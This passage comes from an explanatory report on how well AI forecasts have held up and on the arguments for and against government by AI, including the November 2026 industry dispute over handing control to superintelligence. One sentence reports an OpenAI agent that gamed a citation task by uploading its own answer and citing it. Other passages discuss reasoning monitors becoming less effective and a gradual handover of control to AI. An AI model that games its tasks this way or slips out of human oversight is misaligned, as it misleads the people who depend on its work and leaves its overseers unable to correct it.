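| Gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad was the biggest surprise. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points in July 2025, enough for gold, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Both groups had thought a gold was much more likely to come later. The domain experts' forecast of 8.6% was almost the same as the 8% Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's own forecast of at least 16% was better than either group's.

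All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so together they provide little more evidence than one result would. Any one of them would lead a reader who had trusted the groups equally to favour the domain experts by between two to one and four to one. If the four were independent, the combined odds would be about 65 to one.

The superforecasters' median for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 also looks too low, at $35 million, since a leak put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. They expected an AI to pass a Turing test in 2060 and the domain experts expected it in 2045, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks far better than both.

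Yet superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters made up for weaker results elsewhere on questions where more cautious forecasts proved more accurate. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

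Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

### How researchers' dates moved

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It asks one sample when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another when machines will be able to do the work of every occupation. For each question, the table gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance at 50%.

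| Survey | Responses | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 21% of the people contacted responded. In the latest, 10% did, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, 21 months after asking the questions. It probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. These people see new models first, but they also have the strongest reasons to expect rapid progress.

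The difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Yet respondents in 2023 put the occupations milestone 69 years after the tasks one. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, could not explain the gap. They suggest that it may come partly from the order of the questions, since respondents asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs beforehand, including one they expected to be among the last automated.

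A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Researchers asked half of the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. They asked the others for the chance of reaching it by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. In 2023, respondents given the first wording forecast machines that can do every task in 17 years, while those given the second forecast them in 34 years. The wordings were assigned at random, so the difference in forecasts came from the wording.

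The analysts calculate the headline year rather than taking it directly from anyone's answer. They fit a curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgement calls.

Earlier surveys show little sign that researchers were converging on a date. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the experts they asked in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The latest AI Impacts survey falls in the same range. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when people surveyed in 2016 were asked again in 2019, their combined date was later, having moved from 2062 to 2076. Between the summer of 2022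 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the AI Impacts date moved 13 years earlier.

The researchers' clearest miss so far is in mathematics. In December 2024, their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Alpöge and Claude proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, 28 years before that date. The forecast was odd even at the time, because in the same survey the researchers expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042.

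### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel that answers new questions roughly every month, because surveys taken years apart can't keep up with a field that changes every few months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, which includes 60 superforecasters, a sample of the public, and more than 330 experts, among them computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies.

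The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The panel defines AGI strictly. A system on sale to the public must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much as the human.

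Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so they are earlier than the panel's overall forecast. An overall chance of 50% requires a 62.5% chance on that assumption (50% divided by 80%), which the experts' figures reach at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers. The dates are also for when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

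The panel has been revising its views towards faster change. Between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be as important as electricity by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. Over the same period, the most common comparison among superforecasters changed from credit cards to electricity.

Even the revised forecasts were soon out of date. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such measurements vary a good deal, and Huxiu's figure for the later GPT-6 Astra was only 70 minutes, but the panel had clearly not expected a result so close to its year-end forecast within three weeks.

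Two later surveys covered what AI might do to people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* has the most recent answers found, from June and July 2026. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects American life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 95 by 2100. That is a gain of about two and a half months a year, while Kurzweil's escape velocity requires a gain of twelve months a year. Under rapid progress, the same experts also expect rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate. They give only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more that year, so MacAskill's bet on 15% by 2033 is far above what the panel considers likely.

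### When the fine print decides

In late summer 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts with low forecasts stressed that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years and that the rest would need deep new concepts. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one.

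The pessimists were wrong about the mathematics, but they will probably score well on the 2027 question. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, so it cannot qualify by the end of 2027. If the question resolves no, the 10% forecast will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01.

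The superforecaster Dan Mayland had noticed this rule. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027, almost entirely because of the two-year wait, but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. He took Hassabis's statement seriously and thought he was more likely to underestimate AI than overestimate it. Mayland separated the mathematical question from the administrative one, so his forecast is much more useful than its score will show. Even recognition by 2030 is uncertain, because the Clay Institute took more than seven years to recognise the only earlier solution.

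*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that its panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models.

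### Prediction platforms and an investor's list

Anyone can join the forecasting platform Metaculus, and its users generally expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. In early 2026 they gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). Traders on Polymarket, a betting market, put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9%. Some of the 17-year gap between Metaculus and the panel comes from the panel's stricter definition. Metaculus may also attract people who already think AI is very important. In the summer of 2022 its users put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 30%, compared with 9% among the tournament's superforecasters.

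A small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 produced even earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, though more than half of all respondents thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person over a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than the panel's.

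The platforms did no better on mathematics. In July 2025, traders on the market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* put the chance at 31%. That November, Metaculus users' median date for anyone to solve the next problem was September 2031, as listed beside a related question by isinlor (2020).

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, including those in ForecastBench, where superforecasters had been ahead. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. The systems are weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy, which are more useful for making decisions.

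The State of AI Report offers a different comparison because its leader, the venture capitalist Nathan Benaich, chooses the questions himself. Of its 69 forecasts, 33 were fully correct, a respectable record for mostly unlikely events with a one-year deadline. In an analysis of its forecasts up to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, the report scored 75% on products and company behaviour, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Each of the last two scores rests on only four forecasts, but Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also did better on technology than on governments. The low score on investment is a little surprising, since Benaich is an investor. The report's worst recent miss was a prediction that funding for humanoid robots would dwindle.

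### Why careful forecasters were too slow

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who sits on the expert panel, also expected slower progress than occurred. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

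He says that what company leaders promised in six months generally took six to 18 months, which is too generous to them. That range fits Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic, but not the same forecast applied to the whole industry, and certainly not Musk's dates for AGI. In 2025, forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, so their forecasts were not always too slow.

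Forecasters were slow partly because they tend to start from how often similar events have happened before. This works well in most tournaments because most dramatic events don't happen when predicted. The two simple rules in the 2022 tournament did well for this reason. But AI had never won an olympiad gold medal or proved a famous conjecture, so past frequencies suggested it was unlikely to do either soon, even just before it did.

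Suspicion of hype made this worse. Peter McCluskey, one of the tournament's superforecasters, recalled that many of the others saw recent progress as the same kind of exaggeration that had led to disappointment before. Their suspicion was reasonable given the record of Simon and Minsky, but they were judging the people making predictions rather than the technology. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among those he met, and few people had time to look closely because the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions.

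Forecasters who did follow the trend faced another difficulty, because progress sped up in 2024 and by early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one, which was sensible given the uncertainty, but the faster pace continued.

He also misread what low scores meant. Suppose a model's score on a hard test rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who adds two points every six months will expect 10% a year and a half later, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 32%. At first the two paths are hard to tell apart, and the slower one seems more cautious.

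The same caution helped forecasters on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now. They slightly underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Careful forecasts were wrong mainly about what the best models could do and how much money they would earn.

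### Short-run accuracy and the risk of extinction

In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert at 3%. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median of 10% in December 2024, double the figure from a year earlier, but their question also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power, so their figure isn't comparable with the 2022 ones.

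The domain experts did better on AI benchmarks, but the tournament gives little reason to trust them more on extinction. When the institute sorted participants by accuracy on the 38 questions, the most accurate held much the same views on long-term risk as the least accurate. Forecasting skill could still be useful for judging such risks, since only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and accuracy on hydrogen prices may be unrelated to judgement of machines that could take over the world.

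Correcting the superforecasters' dates would not have changed their estimate of extinction risk much. In a follow-up survey, they put the chance of extinction at 1% if AGI exists by 2070. So the groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after AGI arrived, and a surprising olympiad result has little bearing on that. McCluskey thought the speed and power of AI mattered more, and guessed that about half the disagreement came from different expectations of how powerful AI would become this century.

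The median expert on the newer panel puts the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures, considers only these two scenarios, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75% should raise their estimate of the overall risk from 4% to 8%. The forecasting errors of recent years are therefore a reason for more concern, but they don't justify an estimate close to the 90% or more that MIRI's leaders give.

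Waiting won't settle the dispute, because humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the domain experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people to look for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. Their views were even further apart, with one side putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.12%.

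The tournament's next batch of answers is also due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

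## The case for and against government by AI

Forecasters have mostly estimated what AI will be able to do, but AI-run government also depends on what people decide to let AI do. The best-known ideas about it therefore mix predictions with proposals, and a proposal may be good even if nobody has adopted it.

Software can take part in government to different degrees. It can advise officials or voters, who then make up their own minds. It can decide single cases, such as whether a family qualifies for a benefit. It can make policy by choosing the rules for everyone. Or it can hold final authority, so that no person can overrule it. Software that is only meant to advise can end up making the decisions without anyone noticing. An official who has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will in practice let the software decide most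 of them.

### From spam filters to rule by a superintelligence

Tim O'Reilly, an American technology publisher, made the most modest proposal in a chapter of Code for America's *Beyond Transparency* (2013), a book about open government data. He called it algorithmic regulation, and he started from systems that adjust themselves to get a result, such as spam filters and search engines. In his account, the people who run these systems know what outcome they want, measure in real time whether they are getting it, use algorithms that adjust as new data arrive, and periodically check whether the algorithms themselves are right. A central bank that moves interest rates to hit an inflation target works roughly this way.

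O'Reilly admired ride-hailing companies, which ask passengers to rate drivers and drop those with low ratings. He thought that such data, combined with a reputation system, could work better than any amount of government regulation. Scholars now use his term, "algorithmic regulation", more broadly. Ulbricht (2021) follows the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who defines it as any sustained, intentional attempt to influence behaviour or manage risk through algorithmic decisions.

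In a 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies, argued that direct democracy fails because nobody has time to study every bill. He proposed giving each citizen a software delegate, trained on whatever data the citizen chose to share, that would predict how the citizen would vote and then cast the vote. Citizens could choose among competing delegates and either let theirs vote automatically or check its decisions.

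Hidalgo has since tested part of the idea. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), he and two colleagues trained language models on Brazilians' opinions of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted a person's other opinions better than simply assuming that everyone agrees with the candidate on their own side. Beating so simple a method is weak evidence that a model is accurate enough to vote on laws.

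In *Homo Deus*, Harari predicts that elections will become obsolete once an algorithm can represent people's political opinions better than they can themselves. He cites a study of Facebook users by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in which software judged people's personalities better than their spouses did when it had about 300 pages they had "liked" to work from.

The researchers measured accuracy mainly against users' own questionnaire answers, so on that measure the software could not know users better than they knew themselves. It did predict some facts about users' lives better than their questionnaire scores did, which gives Harari modest support. But voters can change their minds when they hear an argument, and a prediction based on past behaviour doesn't account for that.

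The most ambitious idea is rule by a superintelligence, and its best-known model is Iain Banks's Culture novels. In them, people live in abundance and great personal freedom while machines called Minds make the major decisions. Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis have all cited the novels as a guiding vision, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. The case for such an arrangement, as Obsolete presents it, is that if machines shared people's considered preferences and were far more capable, leaving people in charge might seem like letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship.

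| Idea | What software would do | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly's algorithmic regulation | Decide single cases and adjust rules | Officials, who set the goal and check the results |
| Hidalgo's delegates | Vote on laws | Each citizen, for his or her own vote |
| Harari's prediction | Stand in for voters' opinions | Voters in principle, if they still trusted their own judgement |
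| Rule by a superintelligence | Hold final authority | Nobody |

By December 2026, governments had automated many individual decisions, including some on welfare. Albania had given an AI the title of minister, but no country had replaced its elections with software.

### What machines might do better than officials

Supporters of government by AI argue that it would know more than officials, act faster, treat like cases alike and take no bribes.

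The best evidence on whether AI would know more than human officials comes from decisions about individual cases. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York arrests to predict which defendants would fail to return to court if a judge released them. Nobody could observe what jailed defendants would have done, so the researchers relied on differences between strict and lenient judges. In their simulation, the algorithm could either cut failures to appear by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

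That is a large gain, but the question was unusually well suited to prediction. The law had already said what judges should try to predict, and court records showed whether a released defendant came back. Policy questions are conditional, such as what would happen to employment if parliament raised a tax. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on standard questions but are weaker on conditional ones. They may well improve, but conditional forecasts will always be hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the policy parliament rejected.

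Faster decisions clearly help someone waiting for a pension, but their benefit is doubtful in lawmaking, where some of the delay is meant to give people who would be harmed time to find out and object.

Applying a rule consistently is valuable if the rule is right. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1% of a million applications. That may be a lower error rate than officials achieve. But if all 10,000 errors come from one faulty rule, they will all affect people in the same situation, and a different official might have noticed the problem. Today's language models are not reliably consistent either, since GPT-6 Astra's scores vary widely with the software around it.

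Software has no use for a bribe, so it could replace clerks who demand cash to stamp a form. But people would still write its instructions, supply its data and choose the company that runs it. Bribing one of them could corrupt every decision at once, while bribing a clerk corrupts only a few. An AI can also cheat without being bribed. The OpenAI agent that had to cite a web page uploaded its own answer and cited that. Similar behavior would be a problem in a system that awards public contracts.

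These arguments are strongest for using AI to give advice or decide individual cases, where people can compare the results with what officials did before. They are much weaker for giving AI final authority, because people could no longer replace the AI if they found that it lacked knowledge or honesty.

### Danaher on decisions nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that relying on algorithms that few or no people can follow threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even when the decisions are better. He reasons that a public decision binds people who disagree with it, so it is legitimate only if they can take part in making it and understand the reasons for it. Such algorithms make it harder for people to do either.

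Danaher modelled this argument on an older one about rule by experts. The older argument holds that even if some people know more about politics than others, that doesn't entitle them to rule, because others can reasonably refuse to accept their authority. Danaher considers two responses, resisting the algorithms and finding ways to live with them, such as human review or software that people can interpret. He doubts that either would work without giving up other things people value, since the systems are useful partly for finding patterns that people can't.

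One reply is that human decisions are opaque too. A minister may give a false reason, and nobody can inspect a judge's brain. But a minister can be questioned, voted out or taken to court, and a judge has to publish reasons that a higher court can reject. A government could keep all these checks for decisions that software helped to make.

The checks work only if a person can find the error. Naked Capitalism's *Algorithmic Regulation, “Code is Law,” and the Case of Ferguson* (2014) objected that O'Reilly wanted to automate the enforcement of laws, such as speed limits, with programs that would contain bugs like any others. If the program is secret, a citizen who believes it is wrong cannot look for the bug and has no real appeal. Publishing the code would largely answer this objection for a program made of written rules.

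It would do little for a neural network, whose code does not show why it reached a decision. Some of today's models write out their reasoning, which people can monitor, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that this monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. So Danaher's objection and the case for using these systems both become stronger as the systems become more capable.

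### Values that no data can settle

O'Reilly's method needs a desired outcome before it can measure anything. In February 2014 McCormick asked him on Twitter whether the method fails on "wicked problems", a term from a 1973 essay, because people with competing values don't agree on the outcome. A city could use more data to estimate how much a new road would shorten journeys and how many homes it would destroy, but not to decide how many minutes saved would justify the loss of a home.

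The writer Evgeny Morozov made the same complaint about O'Reilly's whole outlook. P2P Foundation's *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation* quotes him calling it a utopia of "politics without politics". The outlook treats disagreement as a shortage of data, though much disagreement comes from conflicts of interest or ideology. This is a strong objection to automating policy but a weak one to automating spam filtering or anaesthesia, where nearly everyone wants the same thing.

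Hidalgo's delegates avoid part of the problem by asking citizens what they value. They can't guarantee a coherent answer, however. Suppose a town can afford a school, a hospital or a road, and the voters fall into three equal groups:

- school first, then hospital, then road
- hospital first, then road, then school
- road first, then school, then hospital

Two-thirds of the town's voters prefer the school to the hospital, two-thirds prefer the hospital to the road, and two-thirds prefer the road to the school. Delegates that copied every voter perfectly would have the same circular preferences. If the town votes on the school against the hospital and then puts the winner against the road, the road wins. A different order gives a different winner, so whoever sets the order has power over the result, however accurately the delegates predict what voters want.

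AI may be more useful for finding compromises. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues asked small groups in Britain to write down their opinions on divisive questions. A language model then drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The advantage was modest, but it came in the area where critics expect machines to be worst. Participants still decided for themselves whether they agreed with the model's suggestions.

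### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner can't run an economy well because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people. A shipper, for example, might know that one vessel will sail half empty next week. People often can't put what they know into words, but market prices let others act on it without anyone having to collect it.

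Governments have hoped for decades that computers would overcome this. In the early 1970s, Chile's Project Cybersyn tried to manage state-owned industry through a network that sent factory figures to a control room in Santiago. Governments today have far more data, and AI can learn things nobody explicitly stated, as when language models learned that pushing a table also moves whatever is on it.

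That reply addresses only part of Hayek's argument. A model trained on a vast amount of text still lacks information about the half-empty ship unless someone reports it, and people may lie to a planner who will use their answers to set their taxes. Official statistics also describe the economy less well than they used to, because their categories suit factories better than digital services. AI makes central planning less hopeless than it was in 1945, but firms and households can use the same AI, and they already have the local knowledge.

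### Power over the software

Hidalgo's proposal shows how much power the people who run such a system could have. Suppose 52% of citizens support a bill, and their delegates misread a quarter of the citizens on each side. The bill still passes, with (0.75 × 52) + (0.25 × 48) = 51% of the vote. If the delegates misread a quarter of supporters but only a fifth of opponents, support falls to 48.6% and the bill fails. A difference of five percentage points in accuracy reverses the result, and no citizen could detect it from one wrong vote.

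Public audits and competition between providers would help. So would letting citizens correct their delegates, but that would require their attention, and the plan's appeal was that most people would not have to give any.

The heads of AI companies acknowledge the danger of a few people controlling AI, though they are among those people themselves. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman wrote in September 2026 that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extremely powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. Amodei had earlier told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI.

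### What people say when pollsters ask

The best-known polls on government by AI come from the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain. In 2019 it asked people in eight European countries about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. Support was highest in the Netherlands, at 43%.

In 2021 the centre asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data.

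| Country or region, 2021 | Result |
|---|---|
| Europe as a whole | 51% in favour |
| Spain | 66% in favour |
| Italy | 59% in favour |
| Estonia | 56% in favour |
| Germany | 54% against |
| Netherlands | 56% against |
| United Kingdom | 69% against |
| China | 75% in favour |
| United States | 60% against |

The survey doesn't show that half of Europeans wanted to replace politicians with algorithms, as newspapers reported. Its question proposed giving some seats to AI but left most with humans. It also proposed cutting the number of politicians, which could attract people who have no interest in AI. Support did not simply double in two years, because the questions differed, and the Netherlands went from being the most enthusiastic country to having a majority against.

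*Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an experiment in which 572 people in Germany rated different ways of making European Union policy. They rated decisions by AI alone as the least legitimate. When politicians and AI decided together, people rated the process and its results about as highly as the existing system's, though they thought it gave citizens less of a say. These findings are a more plausible guide to what people would accept than the headline figure, and they suggest that people object much less to an AI that advises than to one that rules.

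### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing openly about this question in late 2026. On 22 October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard that he later adapted as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*. He said that many people in the industry quietly expect humans to lose their primacy, and he urged them to reject that future. In early November Sam Altman wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On 18 November he told The New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and that it could happen by accident or design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

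Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He also called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to build it safely.

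On 25 November, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives at rival companies were resisting the idea, which it described as common at Anthropic, that people should let superintelligent systems take over some decisions. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* describes the same report more narrowly, as a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that people will and should hand over authority safely. Nobody has published a count of the employees who think so. Mowshowitz suspects that "top AI executives" mostly meant OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for customers and staff.

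Amodei replied the same day, in an answer NDTV Profit printed in full, that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-government for efficiency. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI, and he called handing government to AI a "terrible idea". His view is close to Danaher's, and Mowshowitz found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

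Amodei distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He has mixed views on automating such tasks, and thinks society may want to slow some automation to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its successors too quickly. He said his rivals sell much the same products and accused some of them of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

The distinction is useful but does not always hold. Checking a tax return and drafting a regulation are both tasks, but if a government automated enough of them, its ministers would be approving work they could not judge. Building the next AI is also a task, but whoever controls that AI might control much else. Amodei partly accepts this, since Anthropic says it doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

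Obsolete criticised his reply on different grounds, arguing that a truly democratic process would begin by asking the public whether to build such machines at all. Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that he favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments but that this would be "the work of years", although he thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, the oversight will come too late. Obsolete also cites an old internal slide in which Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, asked what the company's vision was for a better world and added "utopia ruled by god in a box" in brackets. An old slide, possibly written partly as a joke, is poor evidence of company policy in 2026, but the objection about timing does not depend on it.

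On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

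NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that OpenAI favours using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is calculated from the kind of loss on which GPT-4o and the far more capable o3 scored almost the same, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models alike.

### A handover that nobody chooses

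Altman, Amodei and Wang all reject government by AI, but it could arrive even if nobody wants it. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people do, even people with AI to help them. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong reason to stop interfering. If enough companies do the same, the economy may come to serve machines as much as people, and political power may shift toward machines too.

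A small advantage would be enough for companies that have dropped human approval of AI decisions to take over much of a market. Suppose they start with 10% of the market, and their sales grow 20% a year relative to everyone else's. They will have half of it in about twelve years, even if none of their competitors decides to drop human approval.

The argument is more convincing for companies than for governments. A state does not go bankrupt because its ministers take the time to review decisions themselves, and a law requiring human approval at every company would not put any of them at a disadvantage to domestic competitors. But countries also compete, and one that kept slow human checks on its economy or army might fear falling behind one that did not.

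The companies' conduct supports both sides. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost", so restraint is possible despite competition. But The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others kept releasing advanced models after publicly calling for a slower pace. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but that organisations tend to end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal.

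Mowshowitz thinks no laboratory has a good alternative to handing control to AI. He argues that the companies know people don't want a handover, but that their talk of democracy hides their lack of a plan. The only option he knows of that is at least as good as a handover is not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, has a more specific proposal, in which people would use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep any hostile ones too weak to endanger the world. This would require a limit on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz reports that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

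Ball's own remedies carry a different risk. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that he discussed restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. It argues that this would give a small group of officials and companies a monopoly, which is the other danger Altman described. The objection is fair, although later governments could at least break up a monopoly run by people, if elections still decide who governs.

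Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, has made a smaller proposal that does not depend on settling these questions. It wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. A gradual handover would happen without a vote, so without such figures the public might learn of it only afterwards.

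## What governments have handed to software: Albania, Australia and the Netherlands

Albania was the first country to give an AI the title of minister, but nothing suggests that the AI has awarded a single public contract. Other governments have given more power to much simpler software. Australia used an automated system to demand repayments from more than 400,000 people, and Dutch officials used a risk score to help decide which parents to investigate for fraud.

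### Albania appoints a chatbot

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI bot. He said Diella would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). The Express Tribune's *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts.

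Rama was responding to a real corruption problem. EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, notes that one in four Albanians who used public services admitted paying a bribe in the previous twelve months. Corruption is also a major obstacle to Albania's plan to join the EU.

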